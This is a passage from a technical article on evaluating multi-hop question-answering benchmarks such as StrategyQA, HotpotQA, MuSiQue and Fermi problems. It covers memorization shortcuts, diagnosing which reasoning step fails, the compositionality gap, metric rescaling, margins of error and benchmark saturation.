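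Training on searches in fictional worlds nearly removed the gap for the Qwen models. It only shrank Llama's gap to 3.8 points and widened Phi's to 8.4, although both models improved a great deal on both versions. The Llama and Phi results therefore don't fully support Kabra and colleagues' conclusion that such training closes the gap. Training on real Wikipedia questions kept the gap or widened it, which fits the idea that models learn to use remembered facts when those facts help.

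Not all of the gap between scores on the real and invented versions should count as a shortcut, because remembered facts also help a solver search more efficiently, which is a legitimate use of knowledge. Whether to subtract that advantage depends on what the evaluator wants to know. For a system that will read a company's private documents, the score on invented facts is the better guide. Invented facts stop being new once they are online, so a set that a program can regenerate, like the fictional worlds Kabra and colleagues used for training, will last longer than a fixed one like CofCA.

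### Why yes/no questions are harder to audit

Tao and colleagues did not audit StrategyQA, a Fermi set or any other implicit benchmark. StrategyQA has the annotation needed for an audit because it includes evidence paragraphs for each lookup step. An evaluator could supply the paragraphs for all the steps along with some distractors, delete the paragraphs for one step at a time, and run a control deletion of the same length. Operation steps have no text to delete, which leaves about two deletions per question. It would be best to delete every paragraph that any of the three annotators chose for a step.

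The yes/no format distorts the BNR. A model that depends completely on the evidence, but guesses at random when a piece of it is missing, will still be right half of the time, so its BNR will be 50% even though every step was necessary. A model that guesses at random on every question also gets 50%, and one that always answers "no" gets 0%. The control deletion distinguishes the first two, because the model that uses the evidence keeps its answers when only irrelevant text is removed, while the random guesser loses half of its correct answers. Another solution is to let the model answer that the text is insufficient, as in MuSiQue-Full, and count that as a lost answer.

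The larger problem is that models can answer from memory. Any current model knows roughly when Aristotle lived, so deleting the paragraph with his dates will rarely change its answer. A rate of changed answers near zero would show only that the model didn't need the paragraph. On an implicit question, a model that realises the dates matter and recalls them has done what the question asks, but the deletion test can't distinguish it from a model that has memorised the answer to this famous example.

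Invented names would help here too, as long as the everyday knowledge stays real. The question could become "Could Evan Hale have used a laptop?", asked once with a passage in which Hale died in 1840 and once with a passage in which he was a journalist in 2015. The right answer changes with the date, and a model that guesses has only a one-in-four chance of getting both versions right. The model must still infer that the date matters, though mentioning it in the passage gives a hint. So even a well-made audit would test whether the model used the facts, and only partly whether it could have thought to look for them.

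### A score of 0.98 from a meaningless program

A Fermi estimate is harder to guess than a yes-or-no answer, but it can also be right for bad reasons. Kalyan and colleagues asked their fine-tuned T5 model how many people are airborne over Europe at any moment. The recorded solution multiplies the 1,270,000 people in the air worldwide by the 6.7% of the Earth that Europe covers, which gives 85,090. T5's program multiplied 10,000 people in the air by "around 10 stations in Europe" and got 100,000. It paired the 10,000 with a sub-question about the number of flights in the United States. The result is off by a factor of less than 1.2, so it scored 0.98. Kalyan and colleagues consider such partial successes lucky coincidences.

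On another question, the same model found the right steps but got the wrong answer. To estimate how many jelly beans fill a bucket, its program divided the bucket's volume by a bean's volume, as the recorded solution does. But it made the bucket more than a hundred times too small and the bean four times too large, so it answered 10 instead of 5,583. Kalyan and colleagues give this a score of 0, though their formula would give 0.08. Either way, a meaningless program scores far higher than a sensible one with bad numbers.

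Deleting evidence would reveal little on Fermi questions, even in the versions that supply the facts. If the number of students is removed from the question about a school's water use, a model can guess 500 and still come close to the gold answer, and it doesn't need to be told that a week has seven days. Changing a number is a better test. If the number of students is changed from 516 to 5,160, the estimate should rise tenfold, from 65,016 litres to 650,160. If it stays the same, it did not depend on that fact. When the model gets only the question, there are no supplied facts to change, and the steps it writes down are the only record of how it reached its answer.

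## Finding out which step failed

Deleting the evidence for a step shows whether a correct answer depended on it. To explain a wrong answer, an evaluator does the reverse and supplies what the solver may have been missing. A solver can get "Can a microwave melt a Toyota Prius battery?" wrong in four ways:

- Strategy: it never thinks of comparing a melting point with the temperature a microwave reaches.
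- Retrieval: it plans the comparison but finds no text that gives the melting point.
- Answering a step: it finds the text and misreads it, or recalls a wrong number from training.
- Combining: it has both temperatures and still draws the wrong conclusion.

On explicit questions the wording gives away most of the strategy, but the other three failures remain.

### Adding one piece at a time

An evaluator can run the same questions four times and supply more of the gold annotation each time.

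| Supplied with the question | What can still fail |
|---|---|
| nothing | strategy, retrieval, answering a step, combining |
| gold decomposition | retrieval, answering a step, combining |
| gold decomposition and gold paragraphs | answering a step, combining |
| gold decomposition and gold answers to the lookup steps | combining |

MuSiQue has the annotation for all four runs. StrategyQA records no answers to its steps, though its lists of facts come close.

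Dividing each run's score by the next run's score shows how often each part succeeds, whereas the gain between runs can mislead. Suppose a solver gets each of the four parts right 80% of the time, independently, and never guesses correctly. It answers 41% of the questions unaided, 51% with the decomposition, 64% with the paragraphs as well, and 80% with the step answers too. The gains are 10, 13 and 16 points, so strategy looks like the smallest problem, although every part fails equally often. Each score divided by the next is 0.8. On yes/no questions, the scores must first be corrected for lucky guesses. If a solver knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest at random, its score is *s* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 2*s* − 1.

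Gold paragraphs also supply much of the strategy, even without the decomposition. For example, a solver given a paragraph on the melting point of a battery's material can infer that melting points matter.

### What StrategyQA's first models lacked

The StrategyQA paper, "Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?" (2021), reports several such tests on a RoBERTa model first trained on other question sets. The table shows average accuracy over seven runs on the 490 test questions, where always answering "no" scores 53.9%.

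| Supplied with the question | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| nothing | 63.6 |
| search results for the question | 63.6 |
| search results for the steps of a machine-written decomposition | 61.7 |
| search results for the steps of the gold decomposition | 62.0 |
| gold paragraphs | 70.7 |
| gold paragraphs and decomposition, step answers filled in by a model | 72.0 |

Search results did not raise scores, because the search missed most of the gold paragraphs even with the gold steps as queries. Gold paragraphs raised scores by 7 points, while the variation between runs was about one point. Bad retrieval therefore held these models' scores down considerably.

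Adding the gold decomposition to the gold paragraphs raised accuracy by only 1.3 points, or about six questions. This is only weak evidence that the strategy was easy to find, because the paragraphs already revealed much of it. The gain also depended on answering the earlier steps first. To reach 72.0%, one model answered those steps from the gold paragraphs, and RoBERTa then answered the last step with their answers filled in. When the last step kept its placeholders, as in "Is #1 greater than #2?", accuracy fell to 65.2%.

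Correcting for guessing lowers 63.6% to 27%, 72.0% to 44%, and the experts' 87% to 74%. So even when given the steps and the evidence, the models did far worse than the experts. Part of the gap comes from the annotation, which lacks sufficient evidence for about 12% of the questions. The rest comes from errors in answering the steps and combining the answers, and the experiment can't separate the two because no run supplied gold step answers.

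The machine-written decomposition of "Can a lifeboat rescue people in the Hooke Sea?" is an example of a failed strategy. Its steps are to find the sea's greatest depth, find how deep a lifeboat can dive, and compare the two. Lifeboats don't dive, but an automatic check on the decomposition's form would pass it because the steps are grammatical and fit together.

### Testing the strategy by itself

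Implicit Relations, the 615-question benchmark that Katz and colleagues built from StrategyQA, CREAK and CommonsenseQA 2.0, scores a model's plan for answering a question, not its answer. Given a question about a Lusotitan (a dinosaur) and almond trees, a model should reply that it needs the height of each. Katz and colleagues gave a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model 16 worked examples before each new question. A program paired the model's concepts with the annotators' and compared the meanings of the relations attached to them. The program wrongly accepted about 5% of relations that differed from the annotators' and wrongly rejected 12% of those that matched.

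The model found 93% to 98% of the concepts, but only 53% of the relations on StrategyQA, 54% on CREAK and 59% on CommonsenseQA 2.0. When it saw the list of concepts without the question, it found 32%, 33% and 19% of the relations, respectively. These scores are the baselines, since the properties worth knowing about a president or a tree are often the same whatever the question. The 53% probably understates the model's ability, because a sensible plan gets no credit if no annotator wrote it down.

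Katz and colleagues then gave the model the gold relations and asked for the answer. Accuracy did not improve on any of the three sets, and the number of relations the model found on a question had almost no correlation with whether it answered correctly (between −0.02 and 0.06). They concluded that the main difficulty is probably retrieving facts and reasoning over them, and not planning alone. A narrower possible reading is that a plan alone doesn't help a model that can't write out its steps. The prompt included the fact that the president's year of death was needed, but the model had to answer without first writing down the year, much like RoBERTa with its unfilled placeholders. Reasoning models from 2025 and 2026 do write out their steps, so the result may not carry over to them.

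### Seven hundred wrong answers

Reading wrong answers one by one needs no gold annotation. Yoran and colleagues did this for the method that they tested on seven datasets in 2023. In this method, code-davinci-002 wrote five chains of steps with a web search for each step, then read all five chains and wrote an explanation and an answer. They sorted 100 errors from each dataset, and an error could belong to several classes:

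- Decomposition: no chain contained the necessary steps.
- Retrieval: the search returned nothing relevant, and the model made up an answer to the step.
- Contradiction: the chains contained both a true statement and a false one.
- Explanation: the chains contained a correct explanation, but the model wrote a wrong one.
- Answer: the explanation was correct, but the answer was not.
- Valid answer: the answer was right, or the question was ambiguous.

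| Errors (%) | Decomposition | Retrieval | Contradiction | Explanation | Answer | Valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 24 | 8 | 15 | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| Fermi problems | 39 | 20 | 4 | 17 | 23 | 6 |
| QuaRTz | 6 | 13 | 19 | 11 | 40 | 14 |
| HotpotQA | 24 | 24 | 11 | 11 | 5 | 33 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 4 | 35 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 39 |
| Bamboogle | 8 | 32 | 24 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| FEVEROUS | 14 | 34 | 23 | 20 | 6 | 7 |

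On four of the sets, at least a fifth of the answers marked wrong were valid. Some gold answers were out of date compared with the current Wikipedia that the system searched. Removing these cases before analyzing the errors avoids blaming the model for faults in the answer key.

Among the remaining errors, retrieval and contradiction account for 66% on the explicit sets and 30% on the implicit ones, while wrong explanations and wrong final answers account for 23% and 50%, respectively. The system's errors on explicit questions therefore came mostly from lacking the right facts, while on implicit questions it more often had the facts and misused them.

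The decomposition column fits that contrast less well, because HotpotQA states its steps yet has as many decomposition errors as StrategyQA. One reason is that Yoran and colleagues also counted an error as a decomposition error when the search had found the right text but the model ignored it and invented an answer to the step. Those are failures to answer a step, so the 24% and 39% are upper limits on the share of errors that came from a missing strategy. With 100 errors per dataset, each figure also has a margin of error of up to about 10 points.

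These percentages are shares of the system's wrong answers, which made up about 26% of its StrategyQA answers, so decomposition errors affected only about 6% of all questions. But if the model guesses yes or no after a bad decomposition, half of the guesses are right and never enter the sample of errors, so the true rate could be about 12%. Correct guesses hide far fewer failures when answers are open-ended.

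Yoran and colleagues also tested the combining step more directly. Four of them answered questions using only the system's explanations, limited to ones they had rated highly relevant. On the explicit sets, they and the system had almost the same average score (63.4 and 63.3). On the implicit sets, they scored 71.0 and the system 66.6. Both worked from the same explanations, so the difference arose in drawing the conclusion, though the people may have filled gaps from their own knowledge.

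### When search makes answers worse

Supplying real, imperfect search results instead tests whether retrieval helps a particular system at all. In their paper on irrelevant context, also from 2023, Yoran and colleagues gave Meta's Llama-2-13B no search results, the top Google result for each step, or a passage retrieved for a different question. The table shows results for one of their four prompts, whose worked examples mixed good and poor search results. Scores are F1 for the explicit sets, accuracy for StrategyQA, and the order-of-magnitude score, times 100, for the Fermi problems.

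| Dataset | No search | Top result | Unrelated passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultiHopQA (explicit) | 32.0 | 53.1 | 17.5 |
| Bamboogle (explicit) | 47.4 | 62.7 | 26.3 |
| StrategyQA (implicit) | 65.6 | 59.6 | 52.7 |
| Fermi problems (implicit) | 27.7 | 25.6 | 13.8 |

Search raised the explicit scores by 15 to 21 points and lowered the implicit ones. StrategyQA scores fell with all four prompts, by 1.8 to 6.0 points. On the Fermi problems, the loss was as small as 0.2 points with one prompt, so it is more accurate to say that search didn't help there than that it did harm.

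A poor search result can cause errors at different steps. Yoran and colleagues examined cases where the model was right without search and wrong with it, taking 40 from each dataset for each kind of passage. With low-ranked search results, 68% of the errors on 2WikiMultiHopQA were in the answers to intermediate questions, where the model asked the right question but took the wrong name from the passage. On StrategyQA, 77% were in the intermediate questions themselves, so the passage had led the model to a different strategy. With unrelated passages, however, 60% of the errors on 2WikiMultiHopQA were also in the intermediate questions, so a bad enough passage can lead the model to ask the wrong ones even when the original question states the steps. The samples are small and include only cases where search led to a wrong answer, so they don't describe the models' errors in general.

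The same check showed that in 32% of the StrategyQA cases with low-ranked results, the model had also decomposed the question badly without search and reached the right answer by luck. An evaluator comparing two runs on yes/no questions should therefore check the steps of the "correct" run too.

Training removed the harm from search but produced almost no benefit on implicit questions. Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on about 400 StrategyQA questions with a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages, and it scored 70.1 with search. A version they trained and tested without search scored 69.8. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the corresponding scores were 66.9 and 42.2.

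The more recent *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) confirms that search matters most when the model can't know the facts. It tested three 7-billion-parameter models on four-option questions about events from 2024, after the models' training data ended. Accuracy was 28–33% without search, little better than guessing, and 65–75% with it. But a language model wrote each question from one short extract, so a single good search result probably supplied all the evidence. The paper also reports only final answers, so it doesn't show whether the remaining errors came from missed passages or misread ones. A run with the right extract supplied would show which.

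### The compositionality gap

The compositionality gap, which Press and colleagues introduced alongside Bamboogle in 2022, measures the failure to combine. A model answers each step as a separate question and also answers the full question. Then

gap = (questions with every step right but the full answer wrong) / (questions with every step right).

If a model answers both steps correctly for 60 of 100 questions, and gets the full question right for 36 of those 60, the compositionality gap is 24/60, or 40%. The other 40 questions are excluded because the model lacked at least one of the facts. Some later papers use the same name for the drop in accuracy from single-step to multi-hop questions, a different measure that also includes the effect of missing facts.

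Press's group tested GPT-3 models. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the measurement on newer ones with pairs of operations, such as going from a book to its author and from the author to a year of birth. The prompt contained ten worked examples and an input, with no question in words. On four such tasks with 100 examples each, the results were:

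| Model | Gap (%) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion parameters | 72 |
| Llama 3, 405 billion parameters | 39 |
| GPT-4o | 49 |
| o4-mini (a reasoning model) | 18 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a reasoning model) | 31 |

Increasing model size helped less and less, and the gap did not shrink at all from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model to the 405-billion one. Writing out reasoning first helped more, although o4-mini and GPT-4o differ in other ways too. This fits the finding in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* that learning to answer directly gets rapidly harder as steps are added. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) suggests a possible explanation, based on research into the networks' internals, that a model often identifies the link between the two steps correctly but its later layers do not use it.

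This measurement can mislead because a model may answer a step correctly once without reliably knowing the fact. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a question only if the model answers each sub-question correctly and also answers correctly and consistently when the same fact comes up in several wordings. In tests of open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on 390 questions about dates and the order of events, the stricter condition removed 15–44% of the questions that the usual method would have counted and lowered the failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 points. The usual gap therefore includes some errors caused by unreliable knowledge rather than by a failure to combine the steps, but most of the gap remains under the stricter condition.

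Models with similar knowledge can still differ greatly in how well they combine it. Three models each knew 88–90% of the facts reliably, yet on questions that compare two dates, Qwen3-8B failed on 0 of 17, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 3 of 25 and DeepHermes-3 on 9 of 19. How the facts had to be combined mattered as much as how many there were. On questions with four facts, Qwen3-8B failed 38.5% of the time when it had to step forward in time and 92.9% of the time when it had to rank events.

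Yu and colleagues also supplied all the facts in the prompt, using questions about invented people, places and numbers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered every sub-question correctly for only 36 of 165 questions, and it still got most of those 36 full questions wrong. They report a failure rate of 88.9%, but their figures for the five kinds of question add up to 28 of 36, or 78%. Either way, trouble looking up facts did not cause these failures. When the models could write out their reasoning, failures fell to between a third and a fifth, which is consistent with the comparison of o4-mini with GPT-4o.

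### Where models from 2026 go wrong

Newer benchmarks record the answer to every step, so evaluators can locate an error without supplying paragraphs. Gu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Omanic*, offer 967 four-step questions that students checked and corrected by hand. One asks which party, in the home country of the author of *Candida*, was founded a certain number of years before 1968. That number is how many different three-person committees one can form from seven candidates. The steps are:

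1. Who wrote *Candida*? *Bernard Shaw*
2. What is the country of citizenship of #1? *Ireland*
3. How many three-member committees can seven people form? *35*
4. Which political party in #2 was founded #3 years before 1968? *Fine Gael*

The question states all of these steps, so Omanic can't test whether a model can work out the steps, but it does separate answering them from combining the answers. For each step in the table, the model chooses from four options and is given the correct answers to the earlier steps. The last column gives accuracy on the full question, also with four options.

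| Accuracy (%) | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Full question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, answer only | 85.6 | 87.0 | 84.8 | 66.1 | 49.2 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning written out | 93.8 | 95.7 | 92.7 | 79.6 | 70.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer only | 90.6 | 88.3 | 87.5 | 68.5 | 55.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning written out | 93.6 | 95.9 | 93.4 | 80.1 | 73.1 |

Gu and colleagues interpret the drop at step 4 as a bottleneck in composing several facts. But the model already has the correct earlier answers, so most of the drop must come from the step itself. Step 4 in the example requires an unstated subtraction (1968 − 35 = 1933) before an obscure lookup, so it counts as two steps under StrategyQA's definition. Errors carried over from earlier steps had a smaller effect. When models had to use their own earlier answers, the average error rate at step 4 without written reasoning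 was 33.0%, 4.7 points higher than with the correct ones.

To measure how well models combine steps, Gu and colleagues looked at the questions for which a model had answered all four steps correctly. Averaged over the models, accuracy on the full question was about 60% when the model answered directly and about 82% when it wrote out its reasoning, so the compositionality gap was about 40% and 18% respectively. With four options, some correct steps will have been lucky guesses, which inflates both gaps a little. Written reasoning helped less with each step that the model got wrong, and not at all once three were wrong, because it can help combine facts but can't supply missing ones.

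Omanic also contains a failure that fits none of the four kinds. Written reasoning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's multiple-choice accuracy by 18 points but lowered its exact match on open answers from 20.7% to 14.8%. Gu and colleagues found that the model had often put its answer inside a long text, where the scorer couldn't pick it out.

Two other studies also suggest that models can fail at combining steps. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found that models answered both sub-questions correctly but still failed the two-hop question at rates of up to 18%. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) found that even reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 wrote some reasoning chains that had the right number of steps but were only partly correct.

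*Hop, Skip, and Overthink* also provides the closest thing to recent evidence on strategy. The wording of its inference questions gives few cues, like the question about a paternal grandfather in 2WikiMultiHopQA. DeepSeek-R1 took more steps than needed on 60% of these questions and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did so on 70%, compared with under 20% on bridge questions. An extra step doesn't necessarily make the answer wrong, but the difference suggests that models still have more trouble planning when the wording doesn't contain the plan. For harder strategies, such as those in StrategyQA, the best available figures are from 2021 to 2023 and describe models that wrote short reasoning chains or none.

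### Diagnosing a new system

An evaluator should first remove valid, badly formatted and ambiguous answers from those the scorer rejected. The evaluator should then rerun the same questions with the decomposition, then with the gold paragraphs, then with the step answers, as far as the dataset allows. Comparing the runs question by question gives the number of answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong. If gold paragraphs turn 60 wrong answers right and 25 right answers wrong on a yes/no set, the 25 suggest that many of the 60 are also due to chance, so the net gain of 35 is the better estimate of the improvement. Reading 50 to 100 of the changed answers then shows whether the supplied piece made the difference.

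On implicit questions, the model may have had a good strategy that differs from the decomposition, so it is worth checking the model's own steps before counting a change as a failed strategy.

Fermi problems allow a finer diagnosis, because errors in factors add up on a logarithmic scale. Suppose a model follows the recorded plan for a school's weekly water use and multiplies 7 days by 180 litres per student per day and 250 students. The recorded values are 18 litres and 516 students. The litres are ten times too high, an error of +1 order of magnitude, and the students are too low by a factor of about 2, an error of −0.31. The second error partly cancels the first, so the estimate of 315,000 litres is only 0.69 orders of magnitude too high and scores 0.77. Errors add up this way only when the plan consists of multiplication and division. If the model uses different quantities from those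 in the recorded plan, the evaluator has to judge the plan first, and can then give the model the recorded program without its numbers to see whether a better plan leads to a better estimate.

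## Comparing scores on explicit and implicit benchmarks

Papers often report scores on explicit and implicit benchmarks in one table. Yoran and colleagues did this in 2023 for their method, in which code-davinci-002 reads five reasoning chains before answering. The model is out of date, but the table is a useful example because it mixes three metrics.

| Dataset | Kind | Metric | Questions | Score |
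|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | implicit | accuracy | 1,000 | 73.6 |
| Fermi problems | implicit | order-of-magnitude score, times 100 | 286 | 38.9 |
| QuaRTz | implicit | accuracy | 374 | 81.6 |
| HotpotQA | explicit | token F1 | 500 | 57.0 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | explicit | token F1 | 500 | 67.9 |
| Bamboogle | explicit | token F1 | 120 | 66.5 |
| FEVEROUS | explicit | accuracy | 500 | 69.4 |

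The three scores measure different things, so they don't show that Fermi problems are the hardest, followed by HotpotQA and then StrategyQA. The model gave the right yes or no on 73.6% of the StrategyQA questions. On HotpotQA, 57.0 is the average word overlap between its answers and the gold answers. On the Fermi problems, 38.9 means that its estimates were off by an average of 1.8 orders of magnitude, with each error capped at three.

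### Subtracting the floor

One way to make the scores more alike is to remove what a method with no understanding would earn:

rescaled score = (score − floor) / (100 − floor)

If guessing scores 50 on StrategyQA, the result adjusted for guessing is (73.6 − 50) / 50 = 47%. Always answering 1,000 scores 22 on the Fermi test questions, so the Fermi result becomes (38.9 − 22) / 78 = 22%. If guessing scores 0 on HotpotQA, its result stays at 57%, which is now higher than StrategyQA's.

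The new order is no more reliable than the old one, because it depends on the choice of floors. The Fermi floor of 22 comes from the 558 test questions, which are not the questions behind the 38.9. Yoran and colleagues also ran the same method on the official test sets, where it scored 72.5 on StrategyQA and 39.7 on the Fermi problems. Always answering "no" scores 53.9 on that StrategyQA test set. With this floor and the Fermi floor of 22, the rescaled scores are 40% for StrategyQA and 23% for Fermi.

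The Fermi floor is debatable even on the right questions. Kalyan and colleagues trained a small network to predict a number from the question, without any steps, and it scored 32. With 32 as the floor, the 39.7 falls to 11%. The prompts also named the unit of the gold answer, so a method that always gave one number for litres and another for years would probably beat the single constant too.

F1 has no agreed floor for guessing. In the MuSiQue paper, a model given HotpotQA questions without any passages scored 19.6. Using that score as the floor lowers HotpotQA's 57% to 47%, the same as StrategyQA's first rescaled score. But some of the 19.6 came from facts the model learned in training, so it doesn't measure guessing alone.

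The formula also assumes that a perfect system would score 100. Yoran and colleagues judged that 33% of the HotpotQA answers marked wrong were valid or responded to ambiguous questions, compared with 20% on StrategyQA. Counting these answers as correct would raise the HotpotQA score to roughly 71 and the StrategyQA score to roughly 79, which halves the gap between them.

Rescaling shows how much of a score could be guesswork, but it is a poor way to decide which kind of reasoning is harder. Deciding that would take matched questions with the same facts, steps and answer format, such as "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?" and "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Over several hundred such pairs, the difference in accuracy would give an estimate of how much having to infer the steps lowers accuracy.

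### Why a single average misleads

The three implicit scores in the table average 64.7 and the four explicit ones 65.2. These averages are close only because of which datasets the table includes. Without QuaRTz, whose questions take hardly more than one step, the implicit average drops to 56.3.

Points on one metric also can't be converted into points on the other. A ten-point gain on StrategyQA means one more correct answer in every ten questions, while the same gain on the Fermi problems means that estimates are closer by about 0.3 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of two.

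Averaging also gives the most weight to whichever metric spreads the systems furthest apart. Gu and colleagues scored the same models on the same 967 four-step questions in three ways. These are the results when the models wrote out their reasoning:

| Model | Multiple choice | EM | F1 | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.1 | 14.8 | 32.3 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72.6 | 24.0 | 35.7 | 44.1 |
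| Qwen3-Max | 72.1 | 36.0 | 45.5 | 51.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.8 | 27.1 | 43.6 | 47.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranks first on multiple choice but last on exact match, largely because it put its open answers inside long text. The models are within 2.3 points of each other on multiple choice but 21 points apart on exact match, so averaging the two scores gives the same ranking as exact match alone.

A safer summary compares two systems on each dataset separately. Yoran and colleagues' method beat a majority vote over five chains on all seven sets, by 0.6 to 5.7 points. Rescaling the scores would not change which system did better on each set, although several of the gains are small enough to be due to chance.

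### Best-of-five scores

An oracle score credits the best of several attempts. It is not very informative on yes/no questions, because five random guesses will include the right answer about 97% of the time. With four options, the figure is still about 76%. If one guess is right with probability *p*, at least one of *k* independent guesses is right with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A weaker model can even get a higher best-of-five score. On FEVEROUS, with the same search method, code-davinci-002 scored 64.5 and Vicuna-13B scored 62.3, but their best-of-five scores were 84.1 and 88.7. Vicuna probably gained from being less consistent, since a model that switches between "yes" and "no" is more likely to give the right answer at least once in five tries.

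Oracle scores are more informative for open answers, which are hard to guess. On HotpotQA the best of five chains scored 68.0, against 50.2 for a single chain, so the model sometimes produced the right answer when a single chain missed it. On Fermi problems the best of five estimates scored 65.1, against 38.3 for a single chain. These problems fall in between, because taking the closest of five scattered estimates improves the score even if none of them comes from a better plan.

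### How much a score can vary by chance

A benchmark is a sample of the questions someone could have asked, and another sample would give a different score. For an accuracy *p* on *n* questions, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The formula gives a margin of ±4.0 points for 500 yes/no questions at 70% accuracy and ±8.5 points for 120 questions at 65%. For F1 and the order-of-magnitude score, which allow partial credit on a question, it gives an upper limit on the margin. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions, so a margin of ±2 points at 70% accuracy takes about 2,000 questions, four times the size of StrategyQA's test set.

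The "±" figures in published tables often leave out the margin of error from the choice of questions. Yoran and colleagues report 57.0 ± 0.8 on HotpotQA, where 0.8 is the standard deviation over three runs on the same 500 questions. That measures how much the model's output changes between runs. The margin from the choice of questions is about ±4.3, five times as large.

### Search engines, question subsets and prompts

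Yoran and colleagues also repeated their experiments with the same model and questions, but replaced Google with ColBERTv2, a search method that compares meanings, run on a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018.

| Dataset | Google | Fixed 2018 Wikipedia | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 73.6 | 73.1 | −0.5 |
| Fermi problems | 38.9 | 36.5 | −2.4 |
| QuaRTz | 81.6 | 79.9 | −1.7 |
| HotpotQA | 57.0 | 56.0 | −1.0 |
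| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 67.9 | 53.9 | −14.0 |
| Bamboogle | 66.5 | 50.6 | −15.9 |
| FEVEROUS | 69.4 | 64.5 | −4.9 |

Two of the explicit sets lost 14 points or more, though Yoran and colleagues call the overall decrease slight. 2WikiMultiHopQA looks easier than HotpotQA with Google but harder with the fixed copy. The two averages, nearly tied with Google, are 63.2 for the implicit sets and 56.3 for the explicit sets with the fixed copy. The search method and the collection changed together, so the experiment can't show which caused the losses.

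The retriever also affects the scores of newer systems. In *PhantomEnvironments*, Kabra and colleagues evaluated their search agents with a stronger retriever than the one used in training, which raised the scores of every model, trained or not.

Changing the worked examples in a prompt can move a score almost as much as a new method does. When Yoran and colleagues used a different random set of examples, the majority vote over five chains rose from 51.3 to 56.2 on HotpotQA and fell from 72.2 to 71.0 on StrategyQA. The 4.9-point gain on HotpotQA is close to the 5.7-point lead their own method had over that baseline. Part of the change on StrategyQA may be due to the sample, because the new score comes from 500 questions instead of 1,000.

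Papers rarely use the same questions, and their descriptions of them can be incomplete. Yoran and colleagues say they used all the real Fermi questions in the training and development sets, which they count as 286, but there should be 370 after excluding the 558 test questions. They also warn that their results are not directly comparable with those of earlier systems, which used different models, prompts, question samples and copies of Wikipedia. For example, Self-Ask, a method that writes and answers its own follow-up questions, scored 52.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA in its original version and 63.8 in Yoran and colleagues' version.

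The same questions can be a different test depending on how the model gets the evidence. Kabra's group used the same 500 HotpotQA questions in two papers from 2026. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning*, the prompt contained the gold paragraphs and distractors. In *PhantomEnvironments*, the models had to search for the paragraphs.

### Whether the sets still separate models

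*HotpotQA* and its relatives are only useful for ranking models if the models' scores differ by more than chance. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores have reached a practical ceiling. It uses a measure from Akhtar and colleagues that divides the gap between the best and the *k*-th best model by its standard error:

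R = (*s*₁ − *s*ₖ) / √((*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*ₖ(1 − *s*ₖ)) / *n*^α)

Here *s*₁ and *s*ₖ are the two scores, *n* is the number of questions, and α is a number from 0 to 1. With α = 1 every question counts fully, and lowering α has the same effect as shortening the test. A difference with R below about 2 could be due to chance. The formula assumes the two scores are independent, so a question-by-question comparison can sometimes detect a smaller difference.

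When the passages are supplied, MuSiQue no longer separates strong models. The three models in Tao and colleagues' audit scored within 2.6 points of each other on 790 of its questions, which gives an R of about 1.6 with α = 1. On the rebuilt version of the same questions, the gap was 15 points, which gives an R of about 7.

The older benchmarks MuSiQue and HotpotQA still work well for small models that have to search. In *PhantomEnvironments*, training in fictional worlds raised Qwen2.5-7B's F1 from 24.5 to 44.7 on MuSiQue and from 44.2 to 64.1 on HotpotQA. Llama-3.2-3B started at 9.4 on MuSiQue and 16.8 on HotpotQA.

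FRAMES is close to saturation for systems built for web research. *LiteResearcher* (2026) and *AgentCPM-Explore* (2026), which each present a search agent with only 4 billion parameters, report these scores:

| System | FRAMES (%) |
|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30 billion parameters | 90.6 |
| LiteResearcher, 4 billion | 83.1 |
| AgentCPM-Explore, 4 billion | 82.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 80.7 |
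| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80.2 |

The top system is clearly ahead, but the other four are within three points of one another, and R for that group is about 1.5. *LiteResearcher* states that its model beats AgentCPM-Explore on all eight benchmarks tested, but its 0.4-point lead on FRAMES amounts to about three questions. BrowseComp, a harder set of web-search questions, separates the systems better: Tongyi DeepResearch scored 43.4% and AgentCPM-Explore 24.1%.

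A model with 4 billion parameters can match much larger ones on FRAMES, which suggests that search training and tools matter more there than what a model knows. The scores can't be compared with the FRAMES results in *PhantomEnvironments*, where the trained Qwen2.5-7B reached 35.4, because that figure is a token F1 from searching a collection of Wikipedia sections.

Recent evidence on StrategyQA is harder to use because a model's answers can change between runs. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) asked the models each question three times, and Llama 3.1 70B often switched between "yes" and "no". Its consistency score of 0.287 was the lowest of any model on any dataset in the study. An accuracy of 90% on the 490 test questions has a margin of error of ±2.7 points, so two models that both score in the nineties are practically tied, even before accounting for disputed answers.

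### Wrong labels

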